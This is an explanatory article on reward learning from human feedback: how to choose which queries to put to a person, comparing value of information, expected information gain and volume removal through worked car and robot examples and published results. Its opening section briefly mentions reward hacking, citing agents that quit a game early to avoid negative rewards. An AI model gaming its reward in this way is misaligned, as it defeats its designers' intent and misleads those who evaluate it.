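# Proxies for the value of information: choosing which queries to put to a human in reward learning

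## What a query to a human is worth

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their judgements of behaviour. It is part of reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Usually a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each thing the system might do. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan et al., 2019) points out that such a rule is easy to write for Go but hard for driving a car. A slightly wrong rule can also lead to reward hacking, in which the system earns a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

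In reward learning, people's answers replace the programmer's rule. A query asks a person to judge something, such as one behaviour to rate or two to compare, and a label is the person's answer. An algorithm uses the labels to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how good a person would judge a behaviour to be. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy, the rule by which the system acts or responds, to score well on the reward model. In robotics and simulated control, the behaviour being judged is usually a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. With a language model, it is a written response to a prompt. The generic algorithm in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey repeatedly generates queries, collects labels, refits the reward model and improves the policy against it, drawing each new round of queries from the policy's current behaviour.

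Human answers are the slow and expensive part of reward learning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels take time and money, and that some pairs of language model responses are far more informative than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats choosing comparisons as an experimental design problem, in which each comparison should improve the reward model as much as possible within a limited budget. It is less settled how much careful selection saves. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* put the possible saving at 80 percent of the annotation cost, but Kaufmann and colleagues report that randomly chosen queries have done about as well in some experiments.

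### From labels to a distribution over rewards

To learn from a comparison, an algorithm needs some assumption about how a person's choice relates to the reward in that person's head. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

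For a trajectory, R is the total reward along its steps. If A and B are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If A is better by 1 unit, the person picks A about 73 percent of the time, and if it is better by 2 units, about 88 percent. Only the difference enters the formula, so comparisons can never show whether both behaviours are good or both are bad. Researchers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the labels people gave most probable.

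That procedure yields a single reward function and doesn't show which others would explain the labels equally well, which matters for choosing queries. The Bayesian alternative keeps a posterior, which is the probability distribution over possible reward functions given the answers so far. After each new label, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every reward function by the probability of the label under that function, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and one ranks A above B by 2 units while the other ranks B above A by 2 units. A single label in favour of A moves the odds from 50:50 to about 88:12.

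Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible reward functions, and measured in bits. Four equally likely reward functions have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and certainty has 0. The label in favour of A lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.53. Before the human answers, an algorithm can calculate the expected fall in entropy over the possible labels, which is called the query's expected information gain.

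More labels can't reduce every kind of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) sets out the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and which more labels can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the answers themselves. A passenger who compares two almost identical lane changes will choose more or less at random. Once the reward model has learned that the two are about equal, more labels won't make the next answer easier to predict. A reward model that has no labels on overtaking is uncertain because it lacks data, and a few comparisons would help it a good deal.

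The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model, as the same survey stresses. If a passenger's answers vary with the time of day, the variation looks like noise when the reward model has no access to the time, but the model can learn it once the time is added as an input. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a harder problem. Some uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, yet no amount of data from the usual source removes it, even though one sample from another source would. For example, more comparisons of daytime driving may never show how a passenger wants the car to behave at night.

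The source of the candidate queries therefore matters. In pool-based selection, the algorithm chooses from a fixed set of existing items, such as pairs of responses that a language model has already written. Most work in control instead takes trajectories from the current policy during training. These trajectories show what the system actually does, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that early in training they can be so poor that comparing them is an unnatural task. Query synthesis constructs a new query by optimising or generating it. Reddy and colleagues synthesise whole trajectories by maximising what they call "tractable proxies for the value of information".

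### The value of information

A more accurate reward model is only a means to a better policy. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the reward model is fitted to predict people's comparisons but used to train a policy, and that this mismatch can leave the policy worse than it could be. An ideal rule would choose queries by their effect on the policy's return rather than on the reward model's accuracy.

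The value of information (VOI) does so. Start with the policy that does best on average under the present posterior, and note its expected reward. Then imagine putting query q to a person. For each label y that might come back, update the posterior, find the policy that does best under the updated posterior, and note its expected reward. Average these figures, weighting each by the probability of its label. The VOI is this average, minus the best that is achievable now, minus the cost of asking:

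VOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × max E[R(π) | y] − max E[R(π)] − c(q)

The sum is over the possible labels y, each "max" is over policies π, and c(q) is the cost of the query. The subtraction makes sense only if reward and cost are in the same unit. Lecture slides from Linköping University state this condition for the equivalent quantity in statistics, the expected net gain of sampling. Many authors leave the cost out and compare it with the VOI afterwards. If every query costs the same, the cost doesn't affect which query ranks first, only when to stop asking.

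The idea is older than reward learning. Leonard Savage proved a version of its central theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of sample information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) traces the notion in decision analysis to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) credits a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, with anticipating the idea. Hosiasson also used the example of a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town when bad weather might spoil the pictures. Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

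Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Skyrms proves this theorem in a few lines in *The Value of Knowledge*, following a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Someone who waits for the answer can pick the best act for each possible answer. They could also pick the act they would have chosen beforehand, whatever the answer, so they cannot expect to do worse by waiting. A query therefore has value only if at least one possible answer would change the act, however much the answers reveal.

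Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the decision-maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, then chooses the best act, and is sure in advance of doing both. A neural reward model only approximates Bayesian updating, and reinforcement learning only approximates choosing the best act. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an extra label will help a real system, or even that it will do no harm.

### A worked example

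Suppose a car can either overtake (action A) or stay in its lane (action B). Its software assigns probability 1/4 to each of four hypotheses about the passenger's reward function. The hypotheses differ in whether the passenger is in a hurry and whether the passenger likes the radio on.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | hurried, radio on | hurried, radio off | unhurried, radio on | unhurried, radio off |
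| Reward for action A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for action B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With no further information, A earns 5 on average and B earns 6, so the best policy is to stay in the lane and the best achievable reward is 6.

Suppose the car asks about the radio and the passenger always answers correctly. The answer separates hypotheses 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. If the passenger likes the radio on, hypotheses 1 and 3 remain, each with probability 1/2. Action A still earns 5 on average and B still earns 6, and the same is true after the opposite answer. The car therefore stays in its lane either way, the expected reward after the query is 6, and the VOI is 6 − 6 = 0.

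A query about the hurry would separate hypotheses 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, but in this example the answer is correct only 80 percent of the time. If the answer is "hurried", hypotheses 1 and 2 rise to 0.4 each and hypotheses 3 and 4 fall to 0.1 each. Action A then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the car overtakes. If the answer is "unhurried", action A has an expected reward of only 2, so the car stays in its lane for 6. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected reward after the query is (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, and the VOI is 1. The entropy after either answer is about 1.72 bits, so the query gains only about 0.28 bits. The radio query gains more than three times as much information, so an algorithm that ranked the two queries by information would choose it, even though its VOI is zero.

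Varying the accuracy of the hurry query shows another difference between the two measures. If the answer is correct with probability p, action A yields 10p after the answer "hurried", which beats staying in the lane only when p is above 0.6. A passenger who answers correctly 55 percent of the time gives the car some information, but not enough to change its action. Above 60 percent, the VOI rises linearly with p and reaches 2 for a perfect answer. No query can be worth more than 2 here, because a car that knew the true hypothesis would earn 10, 10, 6 or 6, which averages 8. These figures don't account for the burden of asking. If interrupting the passenger reduces the reward by 1.5, the query with 80 percent accuracy is not worth asking, but the perfect one still is.

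Questions about the radio would have value if the car controlled it, because the answers could then change what the car does. The VOI of a query depends on the available policies and the current state of knowledge, as well as on the query itself.

Some queries in realistic tasks also have zero value. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies agents that incur a penalty for observing rewards, gives the example of states that an agent cannot avoid. The reward in such a state adds the same amount to every policy's return, so querying it is always a waste, however uncertain the reward is. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes more generally that a method designed only to reduce uncertainty in the reward model may spend expensive queries on details that don't affect which policy is best.

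### Why the calculation is out of reach

The example took a few lines of arithmetic because it had four reward functions, two actions and two possible answers. With a neural reward model, each step becomes a large computation. For each candidate query and each label a person might give, the algorithm has to add the label to the data and refit the posterior over reward models. It then has to train a new policy, since the VOI depends on the best policy after the answer, and estimate that policy's expected reward. With a pool of 1,000 pairs and two possible labels for each, choosing a single query takes 2,000 refits and 2,000 runs of reinforcement learning. The real label then changes the posterior, so the algorithm has to repeat the whole process to choose the next query.

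Some methods estimate VOI directly by making simplifying assumptions. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, have a robot ask a person to choose between two actions whenever the estimated value of the answer passes a threshold. To avoid retraining after each answer, they learn Q-functions in advance for a range of possible tasks. A Q-function estimates the total future reward of taking a given action and acting well from then on. When an answer arrives, the robot changes only the weights it uses to average over these tasks. This shortcut is optimistic because it values each action as if the robot could then follow the best policy for the true task, even when the best policies for different tasks later diverge. The calculation also assumes that there will be no more queries, which is pessimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest that the two errors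 may partly cancel. In their driving simulation, where the car had five possible actions, the method scored higher with fewer queries than random questioning or a rule based on uncertainty. However, it requires prior training on tasks that resemble what the person wants.

A language-model assistant can avoid retraining in another way, by adapting to an answer as it reads it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) call exact planning intractable, so their assistant looks only one step ahead. One language model proposes a few guesses about what the user wants, a simulated user answers each candidate question, and a model scores the best action available after each answer. The assistant asks only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. In a household planning task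 with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, against 44 percent for a policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. This is good evidence that VOI is worth estimating where possible, but the assistant never has to account for the effect of retraining, which is the most awkward step in the calculation for reward learning.

Even with more computing power, a designer may lack the information needed to calculate VOI. Reddy and colleagues define VOI as the gain in performance in the environment where the system will finally run, and they do not assume that anyone knows this environment when the queries go out. The value of a label about icy roads, for example, depends on how often the car will meet ice. A designer can assign probabilities to the possible environments and average over them, as *Active Reinforcement Learning* does,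 but this adds computation and requires guessing the probabilities.

The formula also values one query at a time, and the best next query may not belong to the best sequence of queries. In the car example, suppose instead that action A earns 10 under hypotheses 1 and 4 and 0 under hypotheses 2 and 3, while B still earns 6. A perfect answer about either the radio or the hurry leaves A with an average of 5, so each query alone has a VOI of 0, and a rule that looks only one step ahead asks nothing. But the two answers together identify the hypothesis and have a VOI of 2.

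Looking further ahead is possible in principle but quickly becomes impractical. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 queries from a pool of 1,000, even without letting later choices depend on earlier labels. Kaufmann and colleagues give this as the reason why most methods pick queries one by one, or in batches with little coordination. Krause and Guestrin find further difficulties in choosing observations in graphical models, which represent the dependence between variables as a network. When the network is a simple chain, they have an efficient algorithm that finds the best plan. For polytrees, a class of networks only somewhat richer, they prove that choosing the best set of observations is NP^PP-complete, which researchers believe makes it much harder than the hardest problems in NP. Even computing the VOI of a given set is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical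 formula, and this holds for Naive Bayes models, among the simplest in common use. They also note that the usual remedy, choosing greedily one observation at a time, is not guaranteed to perform well in general. These are worst-case results, and a particular problem may be easier, but a neural reward model lacks the chain structure that their efficient algorithm requires.

### What a proxy replaces

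An acquisition function is any score an algorithm uses to rank candidate queries. VOI would be the ideal acquisition function, and a proxy is one used in its place. The proxies in use differ greatly, but all of them involve two substitutions.

One proxy replaces the policy's performance with a simpler target, such as how much less uncertain the reward function would be, or how far a label would change the reward model's predictions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best available act, so the measure of uncertainty depends on the decision. If the decision is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the measure is the variance. If the decision is to report a whole probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to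 the truth, the best report is one's actual belief and the expected loss is the entropy. Expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in entropy, is therefore a true value of information for someone whose job is to report beliefs about the reward function. The car in the example has a different job, so gaining a full bit of information about the radio did not help it.

The other substitution is an approximate posterior. Even the simpler targets require a distribution over the reward model's parameters, and nobody can write down the exact one for a large neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, describes expected information gain as an average over reward models sampled from the posterior. Some methods keep the reward function simple, such as a weighted sum of a few known features, and maintain a distribution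 over the weights. Others train several networks on the same labels and use the spread of their predictions as a rough guide to the posterior uncertainty.

The two substitutions can fail independently. A car that maximised information would ask about the radio even if its posterior were exact. A car with the right target would assign zero value to asking whether the passenger is in a hurry if its posterior had wrongly ruled out hurried passengers.

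## Expected information gain and volume removal

Expected information gain was easy to calculate in the car example, which had only four hypotheses. When a robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, every possible weight vector w is a separate hypothesis. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) still lists information gain as a popular acquisition function. Information gain remains practical because, with a little algebra, we can calculate it without computing the entropy of the weights.

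### Two forms of the same quantity

The definition compares the entropy of the weights before and after the label y:

EIG(q) = H(w) − Σ P(y | q) × H(w | y, q)

Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment by its expected information gain in 1956, and David MacKay applied the idea to choosing training data in 1992. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) lists the difficulties of computing it directly. The algorithm needs a new posterior for each possible label of each candidate query. It then has to find the entropy of a high-dimensional distribution, and estimates from samples tend to be biased. If the reward function has infinitely many parameters, the entropy isn't well defined.

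Their way out starts from the fact that entropy is an average of negative log probabilities. The expected fall in entropy is therefore the average of log P(w | y, q) − log P(w), taken over weights and labels together. By Bayes' rule, the ratio P(w | y, q) / P(w) equals P(y | w, q) / P(y | q). Substituting the second ratio for the first leaves the average unchanged and gives:

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − average over w of H(y | w, q)

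The first term is the entropy of the label under the algorithm's current predictions. The second is the entropy the label would still have, on average, if the algorithm knew the weights. In the car example, the software considered "hurried" and "unhurried" equally likely, so the first term for the hurry query is 1 bit. A passenger who answers correctly 80 percent of the time gives labels with an entropy of 0.72 bits even when the hypothesis is known. The difference is 0.28 bits, the same figure as before, but calculated without updating any probabilities.

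H(y | q) measures all the uncertainty about the label, and subtracting the second term removes the aleatoric part, leaving the epistemic part. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because a query scores highly when the plausible reward functions each predict a label confidently but contradict one another. A rule that uses only the first term can score a query just as highly when its label is random under every plausible reward function. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which that rule repeatedly chose the noisiest queries available.

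The second form also takes much less computation, because it needs only the current posterior. The label of a comparison has two possible values, so its entropy is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability that the human prefers A.

To estimate the score, an algorithm draws M weight vectors from the posterior, usually with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. For each sample wᵢ, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance pᵢ that a person with those weights would prefer A. If p̄ is the mean of these chances, then:

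EIG(q) ≈ h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pᵢ)

The same samples can be used to score every candidate query. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) used 100 samples and a pool of 500,000 queries, so choosing each query required 50 million evaluations of the logistic function but no retraining. The quality of the samples limits the accuracy of the estimate. For neural reward models, the samples usually come from an ensemble of networks.

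### Volume removal

Before that work, the leading proxy in robotics was volume removal. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used it to synthesise comparisons for a simulated car. The possible reward weights can be pictured as a solid region. If people never made mistakes, a comparison between two trajectories would cut the region with a plane, and the label would rule out everything on one side. Since the label isn't known in advance, the algorithm looks for the cut that removes the most on average, which is the one that divides the probability in half.

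Real labels are noisy and rule nothing out completely. Volume removal therefore multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability of the label under it, and measures how far the total falls before rescaling. After label y the remaining total is P(y | q), so the amount removed is 1 − P(y | q). Weighting by the chance of each label gives:

VR(q) = 1 − Σ P(y | q)²

For a comparison, this score depends only on how close the label's predicted probabilities are to 50:50. Without noise, the same would be true of information gain, because its second term would be zero. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) describes the two rules as equivalent in that case. With noise, volume removal can't distinguish uncertainty about the reward from noise in the human's answer, because it lacks the second term.

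Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing a trajectory with itself is a global optimum of volume removal, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. Suppose a query offers K copies of the same trajectory. Whatever the person's weights are, each copy has a 1/K chance of being picked, so the score is 1 − K × (1/K)² = 1 − 1/K. No query with K options can score higher, because the squares of K probabilities that sum to 1 must total at least 1/K. The label multiplies the probability of every weight vector by 1/K, which looks like a large removal, but rescaling restores the distribution the robot started with. Under information gain, the same query scores zero, the lowest possible value.

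Their printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging over the weights, whereas the objective that the robot computes from samples averages before squaring. A pair of identical options is optimal in both versions. It scores better than a perfectly informative question in the printed version and ties with one in the sampled version.

Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, found the same problem in another algorithm that uses unscaled probabilities. In their example, one test is pure noise and the other is noiseless and can rule out some of the hypotheses, but the algorithm scores the first higher, at 0.18 against 0.112. They fix this by subtracting from each score the amount that noise alone would contribute, much as the second term of information gain does.

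Volume removal still worked in practice. Sadigh and colleagues reported that their method learned driving preferences faster than methods that chose queries passively or did not synthesise them. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation problem's many local optima. A numerical optimiser usually stops at one of these before it finds the identical pair, and the query it stops at may be informative. A better optimiser could therefore have made the robot learn more slowly, by finding the identical pair. Even in ordinary use, the method tends towards that degenerate answer. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, notes that volume removal often presents people with very similar trajectories.

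Adding an "about equal" button helps a little. With Bıyık and colleagues' settings, a person facing two identical trajectories would press it 46 percent of the time and choose each trajectory 27 percent of the time. Because the three answers are not equally likely, the identical pair is no longer optimal, but it still scores 0.642 out of a possible 0.667.

### Easy and hard queries

An example from *Asking Easy Questions* shows that the problem extends beyond identical trajectories. A household robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and at first treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be ideal. Volume removal favours asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because the answer would split the range in half, but few people could tell those two speeds apart.

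In this example, suppose the reward falls by 1 unit for each metre per second away from the ideal, and the person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. Someone whose ideal is 1 metre per second then prefers 4.9 to 5.1 by only 0.2 units and picks it 55 percent of the time. If the choice is between 2 and 8, the same person prefers 2 by 6 units and picks it 99.8 percent of the time.

| | 4.9 or 5.1 | 2 or 8 |
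|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted label (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy once the ideal speed is known (bits) | 0.993 | 0.244 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.007 | 0.756 |
| Volume removal, as computed from samples | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot would need more than 100 answers to the first question to learn as much as from one answer to the second, yet volume removal gives both the same score. The difference in information comes entirely from human error. If the person were fifty times as sensitive to speed, both questions would yield about 0.995 bits.

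Information gain thus favours queries that people find easy, without an extra term for easiness. A query scores well when the robot is unsure what the person will say but the person is sure. This preference depends on the assumed model of how people answer, so a wrong model can favour the wrong queries. Information gain also favours options that are far apart. Comparing speeds of 0 and 10 scores 0.763, slightly more than comparing 2 and 8, even though no one wants a robot that reaches for a plate at 0 or 10.

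### Results with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two proxies on an abstract linear system and three robotics tasks: driving past another car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching among obstacles with a Fetch robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. They measured progress by the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the posterior, which is 1 when the two agree perfectly. This figure rose faster with information gain in all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" button.

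It also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning choices of the trajectory with the lower true reward. These are the average numbers per simulated user without the button:

| | Linear system | Driving | Tossing | Fetch arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Volume removal | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

With the button available, wrong answers fell to between 1.1 and 1.7 for information gain and between 2.0 and 2.8 for volume removal. Users pressed the button about 11 times with volume removal and 6 to 9 times with information gain.

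Two things limit this conclusion. The simulated users followed the same model of human choice that the algorithm assumed, which favors a method that relies on that model to find easy questions. The paper also reports that information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries, so most of its improvement in easiness over volume removal came from avoiding volume removal's tendency to ask harder questions than random selection does.

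The user study is better evidence, because real people do not follow the model exactly. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation, and 12 used the physical Fetch arm. Each answered 30 queries, 15 from each proxy in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer information-gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant in driving and tossing but not on the arm.

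At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward function and preferred the one for the reward function learned with information gain (p < 0.05). This last test matters most for the value of a query because it evaluates the resulting behaviour instead of the accuracy of the weights, but it covers only two small tasks and 15 people.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which the robot first watched a demonstration of the task and then asked comparison questions chosen by volume removal. After one demonstration, 10 comparisons brought the robot as close to the true weights as 30 comparisons without a demonstration in driving, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 with the simulated arm. A better starting posterior can thus save more queries than many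 refinements of the acquisition function. More demonstrations did not always help. On the arm, three were worse than one, probably because good demonstrations are harder to give there.

The journal paper also mentions a side effect of easy questions. People judge a robot by what it asks, and later research by Habibian and colleagues found that questions chosen for information gain can make people think the robot hasn't understood what it has already learned.

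### Choosing one query at a time

All these experiments used greedy selection, which takes the highest-scoring query at each step without considering later ones. Planning the best sequence of queries is impractical, so the question is how much worse greedy selection is than that sequence.

The usual justification for greedy selection is submodularity, the mathematical form of diminishing returns. A measure is submodular if adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. As Golovin and Krause (2010) recount, George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if a measure is submodular and never falls as items are added, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value for a set of the same size. The information that a set of labels carries about the weights has both properties, provided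 the answers are independent once the weights are known. *Asking Easy Questions* therefore claimed a guarantee of this kind for its robot, which chooses queries greedily.

The claim did not account for the robot seeing each label before it chooses the next query. Suppose a car is 90 percent sure that its passenger is not in a hurry. It would gain 0.47 bits from a direct question with a fully reliable answer. Suppose it first asks for a hint, which is right 90 percent of the time. With probability 0.18, the hint suggests a hurry, the car's probability of a hurry rises to 50 percent, and the direct question becomes worth 1 bit. Otherwise, the question's value drops to about 0.1 bits. The average over both outcomes is 0.26 bits, which is less than 0.47, as submodularity requires, but after the surprising hint the direct question is worth about twice as much as before.

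Guarantees for queries chosen in response to earlier answers need a stronger property, which Golovin and Krause call adaptive submodularity. A query's expected benefit must never rise as answers come in, whatever those answers are. Information gain lacks this property, as the example shows, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the journal paper that it therefore has no such guarantee. They add that volume removal does have the guarantee, but that this implies little about learning because the guarantee concerns the volume before rescaling.

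When answers are never wrong, a different argument gives a guarantee for greedy selection. Golovin, Krause and Ray consider an algorithm that must identify one hypothesis from such answers. Greedy selection then needs, on average, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many queries as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 7.9.

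The guarantee no longer holds when the aim is to make a good decision rather than identify the exact hypothesis. Golovin and colleagues treat noisy answers as this kind of problem. One of their examples has n equally likely hypotheses, and question t asks whether hypothesis t is true. The decision depends only on whether hypothesis n is true, so one question settles it. A rule that tries to eliminate hypotheses scores all the questions equally and may ask n/2 of them on average, or 500 when n is 1,000. Measuring information about the decision itself avoids this mistake, but it can overlook pairs of questions that are useless separately yet settle the decision together. Golovin and colleagues construct cases where both greedy information gain and one-step VOI need on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the optimal policy.

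The paper also tested the rules on a practical problem. Simulated people chose between pairs of lotteries, with some randomness, and the algorithm had to work out which of four economic theories had produced the choices. Over 1,000 simulated cases, one-step VOI and the noiseless elimination rule did worse than random questions, as did always asking the question with the least predictable answer. Information gain did better than random. The paper's own rule, which scores a question by how well it separates hypotheses that call for different decisions, did best. When the parameters of the theories were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than that rule. A proxy can therefore outperform VOI itself when the algorithm calculates VOI only one step ahead.

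Later work has found conditions under which greedily maximizing information gain works well. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection gathers nearly as much information as possible under persistent noise, where repeating a question gives the same answer even if it is wrong. The proof requires answers to remain distinguishable enough despite the noise, and greedy selection can fail when they do not. Chen and colleagues point out that the result also assumes answers are independent once the target is known. This is reasonable when the target is the full vector of weights, but if the target is the best action, answers are still linked through the underlying weights, and greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly.

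*Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds that are easier to apply. The bounds hold when there is always a question available whose chance of "yes" is within d of one half. If a fraction e of the answers are flipped at random, each question gains at least h(½ + d) − h(e) bits. Dividing the initial entropy by this figure bounds the average number of questions. Starting from 10 bits with d = 0.2, greedy selection needs at most about 11 questions without errors, 24 with 10 percent errors and 63 with 20 percent. Human errors are less uniform than this because they cluster on close pairs, but the numbers show why a method that seeks out close pairs wastes so many questions.

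### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also use information gain to decide when a robot should stop asking questions. They give each query a penalty c(q), such as the time it takes to answer, and choose the query that maximises EIG(q) − c(q). If this maximum is negative, the robot stops. According to their theorem, this is the optimal time to stop. Because of diminishing returns, a query asked later gives no more information on average than it would now, so if every query's penalty exceeds its expected information gain, no sequence of queries is worth asking either.

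The proof covers lists of queries fixed in advance, and a robot that reacts to answers can do better. In the example of the hurried passenger, the hint gains 0.21 bits and the direct question 0.47. Suppose they cost 0.22 and 0.5 bits. Each costs more than it gains, so under the rule the car stops asking. The car could instead ask for the hint, then ask the direct question only if the hint suggests a hurry. In that case the direct question gains 1 bit and costs 0.5. The plan's expected gain minus its expected cost is about 0.08 bits. When queries differ in cost, the rule is therefore a sensible approximation that can end the questions too early.

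The rule can also stop too late. It measures both cost and benefit in bits, and there is no natural way to convert a person's time into bits. In the car example, it could keep asking about the radio even though the VOI was zero. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on 100 simulated users so that questioning ended when the estimated weights had levelled off, then tested it on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The experiment shows that the rule can detect a plateau in learning, but not that the last few questions were worth a real person's attention.

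### Selecting a batch

Choosing each query after the previous label can be slow. The journal paper reports an early user study with volume removal in which the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several participants complained about the wait. An algorithm that uses a neural network also has to retrain it after every label. Many systems therefore choose a batch of b queries, collect all the labels and update once.

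The simplest way to choose a batch of b queries is to take those with the highest individual scores. *BatchBALD* (2019) observes that this common practice amounts to adding up the scores, as if each label brought entirely new information. Suppose the pool for the car contains two wordings of the radio question, each worth 1 bit, and the noisy question about the hurry, worth 0.28 bits. The two radio questions have the highest scores, which add up to 2 bits, but the second answer only repeats the first, so the batch yields 1 bit. One radio question and the hurry question together yield 1.28 bits. The problem is worse in a large pool, because queries similar to a high-scoring one usually score highly too.

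BatchBALD scores a batch by the information that all its labels carry together, instead of summing the queries' individual scores. A duplicate then adds nothing, so the objective favors varied batches without a separate rule. The algorithm builds the batch greedily, and the 63 percent guarantee does apply here, since the robot sees no labels until the batch is complete. But the number of label combinations doubles with each comparison and reaches 1,024 for a batch of 10, so larger batches need sampling.

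Other methods measure diversity directly and with less computation. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) develops several approximations for robotics. One of them starts with a larger group of high-scoring queries, finds the two with the most similar features, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until b queries remain. A larger starting group makes the final batch more varied but its individual queries less informative.

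A later method by Bıyık, Wang and colleagues (2019) uses determinantal point processes, which favour sets whose matrix of scores and similarities has a large determinant. For two queries with equal scores of 1 and similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero for duplicates. Both methods assume that queries with different features provide different information, but two comparisons that look quite different can test the same trade-off between weights. Only the joint calculation would detect that overlap.

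### Other reward functions and other questions

The two-term formula needs only a probability for each label, so it also works when the reward is not a weighted sum. Houlsby and colleagues apply it to Gaussian processes, which place a distribution directly on functions by specifying how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. For each pair of items, the model predicts a difference in reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They derive an accurate closed-form approximation to the information gain. When μ = 0 it simplifies to:

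EIG ≈ 1 − C / √(σ² + C²), with C ≈ 1.04

When the model rates two items as equal with no uncertainty, σ = 0 and comparing them yields no information. As σ grows, the model becomes less certain which item is better, and the expected information gain approaches 1 bit. The full expression is smooth, so an algorithm can follow its gradient to construct a new query instead of searching a pool. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses Gaussian processes to learn robot rewards from actively chosen comparisons.

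Mindermann, Shah and colleagues use a different kind of query in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). They ask a designer to choose between candidate reward functions based on how each would make the system behave in a training environment. The algorithm picks the set of candidates with the highest expected information gain about the true reward, then treats the choice as evidence about what the designer really wants.

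The unknown quantity in the formula can also be a policy's total reward instead of the weights. Houlsby and colleagues show how to separate the parameters of interest from the nuisance parameters and count only information about the former. If the car's designer had marked the passenger's taste in radio as a nuisance parameter, the radio question would have scored zero. But the designer would have had to know beforehand that the radio didn't matter to the driving.

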